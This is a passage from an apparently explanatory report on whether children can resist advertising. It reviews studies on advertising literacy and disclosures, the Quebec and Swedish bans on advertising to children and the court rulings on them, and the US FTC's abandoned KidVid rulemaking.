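A child may also know about advertising but not think of it while watching an advertisement. Rozendaal, Lapierre and colleagues (2011), in *Reconsidering advertising literacy as a defense against advertising effects*, argued that researchers had defined advertising literacy too narrowly, as knowledge about advertising. They expanded the definition to include the child's use of that knowledge while watching and a general dislike or distrust of advertising, an attitude that takes less effort to apply.

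Children can use what they know about advertising only if they recall it while a commercial is entertaining them, and those under about twelve often need a cue to do so. They also need the self-control that Moses and Baldwin had stressed, in particular inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse. Hoek, Rozendaal and colleagues concluded from an experiment with 48 children aged ten to thirteen that inhibitory control plays an important part in countering advertising (*Inhibitory control moderates the relation between advertising literacy activation and advertising susceptibility*, 2020). The sample was small, so the result is only suggestive.

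The gap between having knowledge and using it may also explain why understanding persuasive intent seemed to backfire among children under ten in the Dutch survey. Rozendaal and colleagues suggested that children who know more about advertising take in a commercial more easily, but at that age do not yet argue against it.

### Warnings, labels and lessons

If children have the knowledge but forget to use it, a reminder ought to help. Rozendaal, Buijs and van Reijmersdal (2016), in *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses*, tested this with 159 Dutch children aged eight to ten, who watched part of a television series followed by a commercial for Nutella. Before the break, a friendly cartoon monster warned some of them that "commercials want you to like and buy their products" and others that "commercials are not always fair, sometimes they tell things that are untrue". The monster reappeared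 with a red flag during the commercials for half of the children who had been warned. A control group got no warning.

The warning about selling did not make children more aware of the commercial's purpose or reduce their desire for Nutella. The warning about untruths raised their scepticism from 2.17 to 2.76 on a four-point scale, and more sceptical children wanted Nutella less. The red flag had no additional effect. Rozendaal and colleagues concluded that distrust protects children better than facts about advertising do.

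That conclusion goes a little beyond the results. Desire for Nutella did not differ significantly across the five groups, although it was lowest in the two that heard about untruths. The researchers measured scepticism and desire in the same sitting, so a child who disliked Nutella may have been more willing to call the commercial unfair. The scepticism questions also echoed the warning. Children who heard that commercials sometimes say untrue things then had to say whether this one did, and some may have just repeated what the monster told them.

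In *The effect of influencer marketing of food and a "protective" advertising disclosure*, Coates, Hardman and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 151 children aged nine to eleven to watch one of three YouTube videos featuring an influencer, someone who promotes products to an online following. The influencer promoted a non-food product in one video and an unhealthy snack in the other two, one of which included a notice disclosing the advertising. The researchers then let the children eat as much as they liked of that snack and a rival brand, and measured what they ate.

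Both groups that saw the snack promoted ate more of it than of the rival. The difference was 1.07 standard deviations without the notice and 1.40 with it, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. Children who saw the promotion with the notice ate 41 percent more of the promoted snack than the control group did, while those who saw it without the notice did not differ significantly from the control group. The two groups that saw the promotion may not have differed significantly from each other, so these results don't establish that the notice made children eat more. Coates and colleagues say only that disclosures "may enhance the effect". But the results give no sign that the notice protected children.

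The children's feelings about the influencer may be part of the reason. In *It's Just Addictive People That Make Addictive Videos*, Coates, Hardman and colleagues (2020) showed a similar video to 24 children aged ten and eleven and discussed it with them in small groups. The children understood that the video was meant to persuade them, but they were sympathetic towards YouTubers they knew well.

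Lessons give children more time to learn than a notice does. Packer and colleagues say the food industry often proposes them as an alternative to tighter rules. *Effects of Media Literacy Intervention on Weight-Control Products Digital Marketing Targeting Adolescents*, a 2024 trial, compared teenagers who took four 50-minute lessons with others who had their usual classes. The lessons improved the teenagers' knowledge of digital marketing, made them more critical of it, and made them more confident that they could resist it. Their intention to buy weight-control products fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Such lessons may do some harm if they leave teenagers feeling safer than they are, though the trial did not examine this.

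### When knowledge helps

The more encouraging results come from children who had knowledge that could help them resist the advertisement. In an experiment that Packer and colleagues reviewed, 175 Australian children aged seven to thirteen saw a pop-up advertisement for a cookie three times while searching the internet. Those who better understood that the advertisement was meant to persuade them liked the cookie less, but only if they also knew that it was unhealthy. This makes sense, because knowing that somebody wants you to eat a cookie is no reason to refuse it if you think it is good for you. In a Belgian experiment with 125 children aged eleven to fourteen, those without persuasion knowledge came to like a brand of ice lolly more than those with it did.

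Parents may help as well. In the Dutch survey by Rozendaal and colleagues, children whose parents talked to them more about advertising reported slightly less desire for advertised products. *A Dual-Step and Dual-Process Model of Advertising Effects* recommends teaching children about advertising and buying, and strengthening their automatic habits of self-control. It gives parents the main role, since children learn self-control over purchases largely while shopping with them.

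Knowing about advertising seems most likely to help a child who is about ten or older, understands that advertisements try to persuade as well as sell, remembers this in time, has a reason to refuse and can resist an impulse. No study has tested all these conditions together. A child may meet them when looking at a cookie in a shop with a parent nearby. They are harder to meet when a chatbot gives a child advice in private and the child has no particular reason to think the advice is bad.

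### What this means for age limits

These findings weaken the argument that advertising to children becomes fair above a certain age. Packer and colleagues found no threshold in children's understanding that would justify ending protection at twelve, and argued that reducing young people's exposure would probably work better than labelling advertisements or teaching children about them. The case for protecting the youngest children remains, because a four-year-old who takes a commercial for part of the programme cannot judge it as advertising, and that is unfair whether or not the child then wants the product.

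Nairn wanted regulators to pay less attention to the age of the audience and more to the technique. A regulator could ask whether children can tell that a game is an advertisement, or whether the company is using a favourite character to make them like a food without thinking about it. By 2009 some food companies had promised to cut back on advergames, product placement and licensed characters for less healthy foods, but only in marketing to children under twelve. If these techniques work without conscious judgement, it is hard to see why they should be acceptable for children of twelve and over.

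The same argument can be extended to adults, as Nairn recognised. Most adults will admit to wanting things because of advertisements they knew were advertisements. If recognising an advertisement does not fully protect adults either, a legislator who wants to restrict a technique only for minors needs another reason, such as teenagers' weaker self-control or the harm a product does to children. Otherwise the legislator has to defend restricting it for everyone.

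## Why did Quebec and Sweden ban advertising to children, and how did the bans fare in court?

Quebec and Sweden banned advertising to children because their governments thought children were too young to judge it, and objected to companies using children to get their parents to spend money. Both bans are still in force. In 1989 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld Quebec's ban by three votes to two. In 1997 the European Court of Justice let Sweden keep its ban for Swedish channels, but stopped it from applying the ban to channels that broadcast from other member states.

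### From rules to a ban in Quebec

Quebec first regulated advertising to children under 13 through its Consumer Protection Act of 1971. The government also created a consumer protection agency, the Office de la protection du consommateur. Consumer groups thought the rules were too weak, and one group, founded in 1971, existed solely to abolish advertising to children. The groups argued that children, especially young children, lack the judgement and the money to act as consumers. When the Act came up for revision in 1976, both the Liberal government and the opposition accepted this argument. The new Act passed in December 1978, and its ban on advertising to children took effect on 30 April 1980.

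The fullest account of these events is the Federal-Provincial Committee on Advertising Intended for Children's *The effects of Quebec's legislation prohibiting advertising intended for children* (1985), a joint review by the governments of Canada and Quebec after the ban's first five years. It also describes the milder system used in the other provinces. From 1973, Canada's federal broadcasting regulator required every radio and television station to follow a code written by the broadcasters' own association. The code required truthful claims about a product's size, speed and durability, recommended against advertising to preschoolers, and barred characters from children's programmes from promoting products. The CBC, the national public broadcaster, dropped all advertising from its children's programmes in 1975. Opponents of Quebec's ban stressed in court that this milder system was already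 in place when Quebec chose a ban.

### What the Quebec law prohibits

Section 248 of Quebec's Consumer Protection Act forbids anyone to "make use of commercial advertising directed at persons under thirteen years of age", except where regulations allow it. The ban applies to all media and to everyone who prepares, publishes or broadcasts the advertisement, so an advertising agency or a television station can break the law as well as the company selling the product.

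Section 249 sets out how to decide whether an advertisement is directed at children. A court has to look at the context, and in particular at three factors:

- the nature and intended purpose of the goods
- the manner of presenting the advertisement
- the time and place at which it appears

An advertiser cannot escape simply by buying time in a programme meant for adults or for the whole family.

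The Office published a guide in 1980 showing how it would combine these factors. A toothpaste commercial addressed to parents could run during a cartoon, because toothpaste has little appeal for children, but a toy commercial almost never could. Outside children's programmes, a company could advertise toys if it did so soberly and spoke to adults. If the commercial was partly aimed at children, it could run only where two- to eleven-year-olds made up less than 15 percent of the audience, roughly their share of Quebec's population. For a commercial aimed mainly at children, the limit was 5 percent. The guide listed fantasy, cartoons, heroes, animals, fast cutting and music that children like as signs that a commercial was aimed at children.

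The regulations exempt children's magazines, announcements of children's shows, shop windows and packaging. Even in these cases, advertisers may not directly urge a child to buy something or to ask someone else to buy it, or suggest that owning the product will give the child an advantage over other children.

The law applies even when a product or message is good for children. The Office rejected a yogurt campaign because the manufacturer would not remove its name from the containers. In 1984 it stopped McDonald's from showing a commercial in which its clown, Ronald McDonald, explained why children should wear seatbelts. The committee called such results inconsistencies. They are inconsistent if the law is meant to improve children's health or safety, but they make more sense if the objection is to companies approaching children at all.

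### The Kellogg case

The first important challenge to Quebec's rules was about whether the province had the power to make them. A regulation under the 1971 Act banned cartoons in advertising aimed at children, and Kellogg, the cereal company, used them in its television commercials. Broadcasting is a federal matter in Canada, so Kellogg argued that a province could not decide what appeared on television. In 1978, in *Attorney General of Quebec v. Kellogg's Company of Canada*, a majority of the Supreme Court disagreed. They held that Quebec was regulating the conduct of an advertiser, whatever medium it used, and that any effect on television stations was incidental.

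The toy company Irwin Toy made a similar argument against the 1978 Act. Its case was somewhat stronger than Kellogg's because the new ban was total and, as the committee acknowledged, significantly affected only television. Children did not read newspapers, and advertisers had never used radio much to reach them. The Supreme Court of Canada nonetheless held in *Irwin Toy Ltd. v. Québec (Procureur général)* (1989) that the law was mainly about advertising to children in every medium, and was not a disguised attempt to regulate television. The law also did not conflict with the federal rules on broadcast advertising, since a station could obey both.

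### Irwin Toy and freedom of expression

A Montreal producer who made Irwin Toy's commercials said the ban had raised the company's advertising costs sixfold and made its commercials a tenth as effective. Irwin Toy lost in the Quebec Superior Court. By the time of its appeal, Canada had adopted the Charter of Rights and Freedoms (1982), which protects freedom of expression, and the company added a claim under the Charter. The Quebec Court of Appeal ruled in its favor, holding that the ban violated freedom of expression without sufficient justification. One judge dissented on the justification, and Quebec appealed to the Supreme Court.

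The Charter lets a legislature declare that a law applies notwithstanding certain rights, including freedom of expression, and Quebec had made such a declaration for the Consumer Protection Act, hoping to avoid the question. But declarations expire after five years unless renewed, and Quebec's ran out in June 1987, five months before the hearing. The judges therefore had to decide whether the ban itself was acceptable.

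The court defined expression broadly, as any activity that attempts to convey a meaning, and held that the Charter protects it unless it takes a violent form. Toy commercials fit this definition. Four months earlier, in a case about a Quebec law that required shop signs to be in French only, the court had refused to exclude commercial expression from the Charter's protection, and it saw no reason to make an exception for advertising to children.

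The Supreme Court of Canada also had to consider Quebec's purpose, because many laws affect expression without being aimed at it. It compared a rule against handing out pamphlets with a rule against littering. Both may keep the streets clean, but the first does so by keeping a message from people, while the second concerns only the paper on the ground. The court said the test is whether the harm lies in the meaning of an activity, or in the influence that meaning has on other people's behaviour, rather than in the activity's direct physical result. Quebec objected to toy commercials because their message influenced what children wanted, and all five judges agreed that the ban limited freedom of expression.

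### How the majority justified the ban

The Charter permits reasonable limits on rights if they are prescribed by law and the government can justify them. Under the test the court had set in *R. v. Oakes* (1986), a government must show that its aim is pressing and substantial and that the measure is rationally connected to that aim. It must also show that the measure impairs the right as little as possible and that its harm is not out of proportion to its benefits.

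Opponents said that sections 248 and 249 were too vague to count as law. Advertisers had long complained that the vagueness forced them to consult lawyers before every campaign. The Office had refused to approve commercials for Jello and Dream Whip, a dessert topping for the whole family, because it found them too appealing to children. The court held that the two sections gave judges enough guidance. This seems right for toys, but it is harder to predict how much a child will enjoy a dessert commercial.

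The majority accepted that Quebec's aim was to protect a group especially vulnerable to seduction and manipulation by advertisers. It allowed the province to support this aim with research published after the Act was passed. A government defending an old law against a challenge may use the best current evidence to show that the law's original purpose still matters, but it may not invent a new purpose.

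The most important evidence on the age limit was a 1981 report by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, written during a failed attempt to restrict advertising to children in the United States. It found that children up to about six cannot recognise persuasive intent and tend to believe commercials. From this the majority concluded that television advertising aimed at young children was "per se manipulative". The evidence on older children was much less clear. The other studies Quebec filed suggested that children start to understand advertising as well as adults do sometime between seven and adolescence.

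The Court of Appeal had concluded that Quebec could justify a ban only up to the age of six. The Supreme Court majority disagreed. It reasoned that because the studies did not establish an exact cutoff, the legislature only had to choose a reasonable one, and could protect more children than those whose vulnerability was beyond dispute. The findings about children aged two to six showed that there was a real problem, and the court left Quebec to decide how far up the age range it extended.

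The majority also said that Quebec had shown, on the balance of probabilities, that advertising manipulates children up to thirteen. The studies the majority described don't really establish this for the older children. The ruling is easier to defend as a decision about who should choose when experts disagree. Later research tends to support Quebec's choice, at least on children's understanding, since most of the eleven- and twelve-year-olds Carter and colleagues tested showed no awareness of persuasive intent.

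**The need for a total ban.** The majority readily found a rational connection between banning advertising to children and protecting them from it. It had more difficulty explaining why a complete ban impaired expression as little as possible when the rest of Canada relied on a code. The court reviewed that code, the CBC's policy and surveys of other countries' rules, and conceded that less intrusive options existed, but found that they reflected more modest aims. A code that requires honest commercials protects children from lies, but not from truthful commercials that a five-year-old cannot recognise as persuasion.

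The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada also relaxed the test for cases where a legislature uses disputed social science to weigh the interests of one group, such as children, against those of another, such as advertisers. It held that judges should give legislatures more room in these cases than in criminal prosecutions, where the state is the individual's direct opponent and judges can assess fairly confidently whether it could have used milder means. The Court refused to make legislatures choose "the least ambitious means to protect vulnerable groups".

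The ban's limited scope helped Quebec's case. Companies could still advertise toys to the parents who would pay for them, and could take part in non-commercial educational advertising for children. The majority thought the ban mainly cost advertisers revenue, and that they could respond by finding new ways to market children's products.

The committee, whose report was before the court, had already looked for a compromise between a ban and a code but had not found one. Allowing advertisements only for products that are good for children would have required the Office to judge each product's worth. Relaxing the rules on style would have made little difference, because a gentle commercial has the same purpose as a loud one. Raising the 15 percent limit would have let advertisers reach the children the law was protecting. These are decent arguments against the three compromises, but they do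 not rule out others, such as a ban that stops at age seven or eight.

### The dissent

Two of the five judges, McIntyre and Beetz, would have struck the ban down. They agreed that it limited freedom of expression, but did not think Quebec had shown that advertising put children's welfare at risk. Even if Quebec had shown this, they thought a total ban below an arbitrary age made no attempt to be proportionate. McIntyre, who wrote the opinion, pointed out that people who restrict expression usually say they do it for the benefit of those kept from hearing it, and compared Quebec's reasoning with the early church's refusal to let people read the scriptures in their own language.

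The comparison is exaggerated, because Quebec kept no information from parents, and a child who misses a toy truck commercial loses much less than a believer who cannot read the Bible. The point about evidence is stronger. The majority had good evidence that young children misunderstand advertising but much less that it harms them, so it treated the manipulation itself as the harm. Readers will accept that step if they think it wrong to persuade people who cannot recognise persuasion, but will side with McIntyre if they want to see an injury first.

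### Sweden's ban

Sweden banned television advertising to children when commercial television began there, around 1990, so its channels had never depended on the money. The ban covers only television. *Ban on Advertising to Children*, a page from the American research group ILSR, gives an English text of the version in the Radio and TV Law of 1996. Under that law, an advertisement may not aim to capture the attention of children under 12, and a channel may not show advertisements immediately before or after a programme, or part of one, that is meant mainly for children of that age. The second rule is easier to enforce because nobody has to work out what the advertiser intended.

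The Swedish government's reasons resembled Quebec's. Cordes (2000) reported in the newspaper European Voice that it considered the ban necessary to stop children from falling prey to advertising campaigns and pestering their parents to take them shopping. In its foreword to Bjurström's 1994 review, the Swedish consumer board treated the matter as an ethical question that research could not settle.

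Bjurström's research review appeared only after the ban, although people outside Sweden often said the ban was based on it. Bjurström was unhappy with how others used the research. According to Marketing Week's *Swedish TV ad ban drive ‘flawed’ by interpretation*, Bjurström told an Advertising Association conference that it would be wrong to infer from the research that children under 12 do not understand advertising. Bjurström said that some 12-year-olds do not fully grasp the messages in advertisements, but neither do some 25-year-olds.

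The industry welcomed these remarks, which weaken the claim that the age of twelve was chosen on scientific grounds. But they barely weaken the consumer board's position, which is a moral judgement about how companies should treat children and doesn't depend on every eleven-year-old misunderstanding commercials.

### De Agostini and broadcasts from abroad

TV3 broadcast to Sweden, Denmark and Norway by satellite from England. As Kabel (1997) explains in *Three Swedish TV Cases Interpreting the `Television without Frontiers' Directive*, viewers in all three countries saw the same pictures, with sound in their own language. TV3 and the Swedish channel TV4 both ran a commercial for a children's magazine about dinosaurs, which an Italian publishing group printed in Italy and sold in Sweden through a subsidiary, De Agostini. The Swedish consumer ombudsman took De Agostini to the Market Court,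 which handles consumer and marketing disputes, and that court asked the European Court of Justice what European law allowed.

Under the 1989 European directive Television without Frontiers, a broadcaster follows the rules of the country where it is based, and other member states must let its programmes in. The directive was meant to spare channels from satisfying a different regulator in every country they reached. Each country may set stricter rules for its own broadcasters.

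The court held that Sweden could not apply its ban to TV3. The directive already contained rules to protect minors from advertising, such as a ban on directly encouraging them to persuade their parents to buy something. England was responsible for making TV3 obey those rules, and a second check in Sweden under a different standard would have defeated the purpose of the system.

Sweden could still use its general law on misleading advertising against De Agostini as the advertiser, even over a commercial broadcast from England, as long as it did not block the broadcast itself. It could also apply the ban on advertising to children to Swedish channels such as TV4, if this did not unfairly obstruct trade between member states.

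De Agostini argued that Sweden's ban could weigh more heavily on foreign sellers, even though it applied to everyone equally. A foreign publisher unknown in Sweden needed television to break into the market, whereas Swedish publishers already had readers and a name. The European court accepted that a complete ban on one type of promotion might have this effect, and left it to the Swedish court to find out whether it did. If so, Sweden would have to show that the ban served an important public purpose and was proportionate to it. The Swedish judges then had to consider whether the ban violated the free movement of services, and whether Sweden could apply its misleading-advertising rules to broadcasts from abroad (Hillerström, 1999, *The Market Court's Judgement in the De Agostini-Case*).

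After the ruling, advertisers could still reach Swedish children through TV3, which could show commercials in Swedish that the law kept off TV4. This helps explain why the Swedish government wanted the whole European Union to adopt its rules. It planned to press for this when it took over the Union's presidency in 2001, but Cordes found advertising agencies unworried, and the British government was not persuaded that a ban was necessary or practical. No EU-wide ban followed. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, Sweden's current Radio and Television Act, from 2010, keeps the ban on advertising to children under 12, which goes beyond the minimum that European law requires.

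### Other objections and the replies to them

Quebec also had trouble with broadcasts from abroad. Its broadcasters and advertisers called the ban pointless because American channels carried plenty of children's commercials for products on sale in Quebec. In 1983, American stations accounted for 20 percent of the viewing hours of all Montreal children aged two to eleven, but only 9 percent among French speakers. The Office considered banning such commercials from cable television but decided to wait for the courts to rule on the main law.

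Many opponents thought that parents, not the state, should decide what children watched and teach them about advertising. Advertisers added that children would have to live with commercials as adults, and that keeping commercials from them confined them to a ghetto. The first objection reflects a real disagreement about the role of government, and the Office did little to settle it by replying that the ban was a sign of social progress. The advertisers' argument assumes that children learn about commercials by seeing them, but the evidence from heavy television viewers gives this little support. Quebec's children also continued to see commercials meant for adults, so they still had many chances to learn this way.

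The committee was most worried by the objection that advertisers who could not address children would have little reason to pay for programmes that only children watched. Weekly hours of children's programmes on Montreal's two main private stations fell by about half between 1979 and 1983. Télé-Métropole, which ran one of the stations, said it could not afford anything like *Passe-partout*, an educational series that cost $40,000 per half hour, when its own most popular show cost half as much and brought in good advertising revenue.

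The committee took this seriously, but doubted that repeal would help. Private stations had replaced children's programmes with family ones, which carry ordinary commercials, and had lost no revenue overall. If the ban ended, nothing would require them to spend the extra money on children's programmes. The committee recommended keeping the law and requiring Radio-Québec, the province's public educational channel, to produce and show a minimum amount of children's programming. The Office had similarly argued that society should find a way to pay for programmes that didn't depend on children watching commercials.

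The public was less sure. In a January 1985 poll, 43 percent of Quebecers wanted to prohibit television advertising to children and 32 percent wanted to allow it, while most of the rest said it depended. The pollsters then asked what should happen to the law if it reduced the number of children's programmes. In that case, 34 percent would keep it as it was, 40 percent would loosen it and 19 percent would repeal it. The pollsters were assuming that the law reduced the number of programmes, which the committee thought likely but had not proved.

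### The reasons given for the bans

Supporters of the bans gave several reasons and often combined them. But each reason depends on something different, and some have little to do with what a child understands.

| Reason | Who gave it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Children cannot judge advertising critically | Quebec's supporters of a ban, the Supreme Court majority | The age at which children understand advertising |
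| Children have no money, so they are not really consumers | Quebec's supporters of a ban | Who pays |
| Advertisers use children to put pressure on parents | Quebec's supporters of a ban, the Swedish government | Whether children ask and parents give in |
| Advertising causes conflict in families | Quebec's supporters of a ban | How families deal with such requests |
| Advertising creates superficial needs and shows children an abundance they do not have | Quebec's supporters of a ban | A view of what is good for children |
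| The products are mostly sweet foods and toys of little educational value | Quebec's supporters of a ban | The product |
| Advertisers exploit a child's trust in or dependence on an adult | The Office's 1980 guide, the European directive | The relationship involved |
| It is wrong for companies to target children | The Swedish consumer board | A moral judgement |

The Supreme Court majority upheld Quebec's ban for the first reason, children's limited understanding of commercials. This reason leads most naturally to an age limit, but research can also weaken it most easily, by showing that children of a given age understand more than legislators assumed. Such a finding would not weaken the argument about pressure on parents, because an eleven-year-old who fully understands commercials may be better at pressuring parents than a five-year-old who doesn't.

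Trust was the reason that received the least attention at the time. The Office's 1980 guide listed signs that an advertisement was aimed at children. One was an especially strong emphasis on the bond between parent and child, or on a child's dependence on another adult such as a teacher, in a way that unduly exploited the bond. The European directive was broader. It prohibited television advertisements from exploiting the special trust that minors place in parents, teachers or other people, and it covered all minors, including teenagers well past the age limits in Quebec and Sweden.

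## Why did the United States stop short of a ban?

In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection, proposed a ban on television advertising to young children. It dropped the plan three years later, after Congress cut the agency's powers and FTC staff failed to find a workable rule. The staff's final report nevertheless accepted that young children cannot evaluate advertising, and the Supreme Court of Canada later relied on that finding to uphold Quebec's ban.

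### From petitions to a proposed ban

American campaigners first turned to a different regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters. According to an FCC notice, Action for Children's Television asked it in February 1970 to keep all commercials and sponsors out of children's programmes. The FCC adopted much milder rules in 1974. *Food Advertising and Marketing Directed at Children and Adolescents in the US* reports that they limited advertising in children's programmes to 12 minutes an hour on weekdays and 9.5 at weekends. The rules also required a clear separation between programmes and commercials, which ruled out host-selling, where a programme's character or presenter sells products to the children watching.

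The campaigners then turned to the FTC. Action for Children's Television petitioned for a ban on candy commercials aimed at children, and the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a nutrition group, wanted one on commercials for sugary snacks. Consumers Union also petitioned, and the head of the Food and Drug Administration urged the FTC to act because of the damage to children's teeth. In response, the FTC opened a rulemaking, the procedure by which an agency writes binding rules for a whole industry, and it became known as KidVid.

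Tracy Westen ran the proceeding and later described it in a talk. According to Westen's *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, children aged two to eleven watched about 25 hours of television a week and saw at least 20,000 commercials a year, 7,000 of them for sugared products. The average eighteen-year-old had fourteen decayed teeth.

The FTC published three proposals on 27 April 1978:

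1. a ban on all television advertising, for any product, where the intended or actual audience included many children too young to know that commercials are meant to sell things (at first taken to mean those under eight)
2. a ban on television advertising of the sugared foods most dangerous to teeth, where the audience included a significant proportion of children aged eight to eleven
3. a requirement that companies advertising other sugared foods to this older group pay for health or nutrition messages to balance the commercials

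The commissioners also asked for comments on milder options, such as limiting the number of commercials or the techniques they could use.

### Unfair, deceptive or both

The FTC may act only against practices that are unfair or deceptive. Westen says the staff started with deception, which in FTC law includes omitting an important fact. The agency had, for example, stopped advertisers from dressing actors in white coats, because viewers would assume that doctors recommended the product. The staff reasoned that a child who does not know that a message is an advertisement is missing an equally important fact. One psychologist told them that very young children see Tony the Tiger, the cartoon mascot of a sugared cereal, as a friend who loves them and wants them to grow up big and strong.

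Unfairness was a broader and less settled idea. In *Three Rules and a Constitution*, MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz trace it to a 1964 FTC rule on cigarette warnings, whose definition of unfairness the US Supreme Court adopted in 1972. The KidVid staff argued that sugar commercials were unfair because they led children to take health risks they could not judge. They pointed out that the law already lets minors cancel contracts and requires homeowners to fence their swimming pools.

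Mnookin and Foote (1980), in *The "kid vid" crusade*, objected that the FTC had relied mainly on unfairness, which had few precedents, rather than deception, which was well established and had clearer limits, though the official notice used both terms. Deception suits the first proposal well, since a four-year-old may take a commercial for friendly advice, but it suits the sugar proposals less well because the staff accepted that older children knew they were watching advertisements. The unfairness argument for the sugar proposals also had a weakness. The staff compared sugar commercials with cigarette commercials, but *The FTC and Children's Advertising*, a 1978 article in the magazine Regulation, pointed out that the FTC itself had said in 1964 that cigarettes, unlike candy, are harmful even in small amounts.

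### The national nanny

On 1 March 1978, before the proposals were official, a Washington Post editorial called them "a preposterous intervention" that would make the FTC "a great national nanny". It argued that the agency wanted to protect children from their parents' weaknesses and parents from their children's wailing, and that neither was the government's job.

The FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had expected politicians to avoid siding with junk food advertisers against the American family. In *Stoning the National Nanny* (1981), he explained that the editorial did so much damage because it came from a liberal newspaper that usually supported the agency, and its ridicule showed members of Congress that they could attack the proposal at little risk. It also let the industry present itself as the defender of parents, a role the FTC had counted on playing.

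The industries opposed to KidVid raised $16 million, which Westen puts at a quarter of the FTC's budget. Their lobbyist Tom Boggs told Pertschuk of a meeting with representatives of 32 companies and associations. Cereal, candy, sugar and toy companies took part, as did broadcasters and wheat farmers. The cigarette industry joined them because it feared being next. Westen later thought it was a mistake to put all the remedies in one proceeding, because this united opponents who might otherwise have stayed out of each other's fights.

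The public seems to have supported a ban. Pertschuk (1982), in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Advertising Deregulation*, cites a 1979 Harris poll in which 78 percent supported a ban on broadcast advertising of sugary products to children, and 72 percent supported a ban on all advertising to children under eight. ABC, a television network that stood to lose money from a ban, paid for the poll, so it is unlikely to have been slanted in the FTC's favour. But this support may not have put much pressure on Congress, since answering a poll takes much less effort than lobbying.

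### The fight over the chairman

Advertisers also tried to remove Pertschuk from the proceeding. In a speech to an Action for Children's Television conference in November 1977, Pertschuk had said that advertisers exploit children's credulousness. Four trade associations argued that the speech showed Pertschuk had already decided the matter. Pertschuk refused to withdraw, and the other commissioners agreed, so the associations sued, joined by Kellogg. In November 1978 a federal judge barred Pertschuk from taking part.

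The judge had used the test that applies when an agency decides whether a particular company has broken the law. Under that test, an official must step aside if a disinterested observer could conclude that the official has "in some measure" prejudged the case. The D.C. Circuit appeals court overturned the order in *Association of National Advertisers, Inc., et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980). It held that writing a general rule is more like legislating, and that officials who do it must be free to discuss policy in public. A court should disqualify them only on clear and convincing evidence of "an unalterably closed mind". Pertschuk withdrew anyway to make the proceeding look fair, which left four commissioners to vote.

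### What Congress did in 1980

KidVid was only one of the complaints about the FTC that reached Congress. *The FTC in the 1980's* (Riegel, 1981) describes a backlash in which industries persuaded Congress to reduce the agency's authority over funerals, insurance, product standards and trademarks as well as children's advertising. Congress let the agency's funding lapse, and the FTC briefly shut down in the spring of 1980.

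Beales (2004), in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, attributes the shutdown to a reaction against KidVid, "a grossly overreaching proposal", more than to lobbyists. Beales was then running the FTC's consumer protection bureau and arguing against a new ban on food advertising. Pertschuk blames the lobbyists and a general revolt against regulation. Funeral directors also opposed the agency, though they had no stake in cereal commercials, so it would probably have been in trouble even without KidVid, but KidVid made it much easier to mock.

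The FTC Improvements Act of 1980 barred the agency from issuing a rule in the pending children's advertising proceeding, "or in any substantially similar proceeding", on the basis that such advertising is "an unfair act or practice". The FTC can still act against individual companies for unfair advertising to children, and on paper it can still write a rule against deceptive advertising to them. Nader (1999), in *Why is the Government Protecting Corporations That Prey on Kids?*, therefore overstated the Act's reach when calling for its repeal almost twenty years later and describing it as a ban on any rule that would protect children from exploitative advertising.

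The limit still appears to be in force. Beales quoted it from the US Code in 2004. In CatholicPhilly's *A long history of advertising to kids* (2017), law professor Angela Campbell said Congress had revoked the FTC's authority to make rules on unfair advertising to children. She mentioned no repeal.

The FTC also narrowed its own definition of unfairness in 1980, hoping to save what remained of that power, and Congress later wrote the new definition into law. A practice is now unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC may treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for its decision. An argument that it is simply wrong to sell to four-year-olds, like the one the Swedish consumer board made, would therefore not be enough.

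The definition works better when a practice costs parents money without their knowledge. In the early 1990s the FTC acted against television commercials in which Santa Claus, Popeye or the Easter Bunny urged children to call premium-rate telephone numbers. The calls typically cost $2 for the first minute and went on the parents' bill. Congress then passed a law on such numbers, and under it the FTC issued the country's only ban on advertising to children, which covers ads for these numbers aimed at children under 12.

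### Why the staff gave up

By the time the staff completed their final report on 31 March 1981, President Reagan had taken office and there were no longer enough votes for a rule. Westen calls the report "a message in a bottle" for later campaigners. It drew on more than 60,000 pages of written comments and 6,000 pages of hearing transcripts.

The staff largely held to their position on the main psychological question but lowered the age. They concluded that children aged six and under trust commercials indiscriminately and do not understand that advertising is biased. They then rejected every remedy they considered.

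Warnings and disclosures would not help, because a child who cannot understand what a commercial is for cannot use a notice about it.

A ban based on the audience would cover either too little or too much. If it applied to programmes where children aged two to six made up at least half the audience, or even 30 percent, it would affect only one network programme, *Captain Kangaroo*, a much-praised show for small children. Lowering the share to 20 percent would bring in 24 network programmes, mostly on weekend mornings. But young children did only 13 percent of their viewing at those times, so they would still see most of the commercials they saw before. Up to 80 percent of the audience for the affected programmes would be older children and adults, to whom the reason for the ban did not apply. Beales, who had studied local commercials for the proceeding as an FTC economist, found a similar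 pattern there.

A ban based on content had the same problem of mixed ages, since what appeals to a five-year-old tends to appeal to a nine-year-old too. The staff also did not know how to define a commercial "aimed at" young children, and Westen asks whether the test should be the advertiser's intent or the commercial's effect. A ban covering the programmes young children liked best would have included *I Love Lucy*, a situation comedy for the whole family, which was at the top of the list.

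The staff also worried, as Quebec's committee would a few years later, that a ban would take money away from the programmes that served young children best. Westen privately thought that the FCC could require broadcasters to show these programmes without commercials, but the FTC could not promise this on the FCC's behalf.

The sugar proposals failed for other reasons. How much a food damages teeth depends on its sugar content, how often people eat it, and how long it sticks to their teeth. A rule based on tooth decay might have banned commercials for raisins and allowed them for soft drinks. Dental researchers did not agree on how to measure a food's risk. The staff also found little evidence that commercials made children eat more sugar. Nor could they show that commercials gave children lasting false ideas about nutrition, which they needed to do to justify making advertisers pay for health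 messages.

The staff concluded that television advertising to children was "a legitimate cause for public concern" but that the FTC had no workable solution at the time. The commissioners agreed and closed the proceeding that autumn.

### How good were the reasons?

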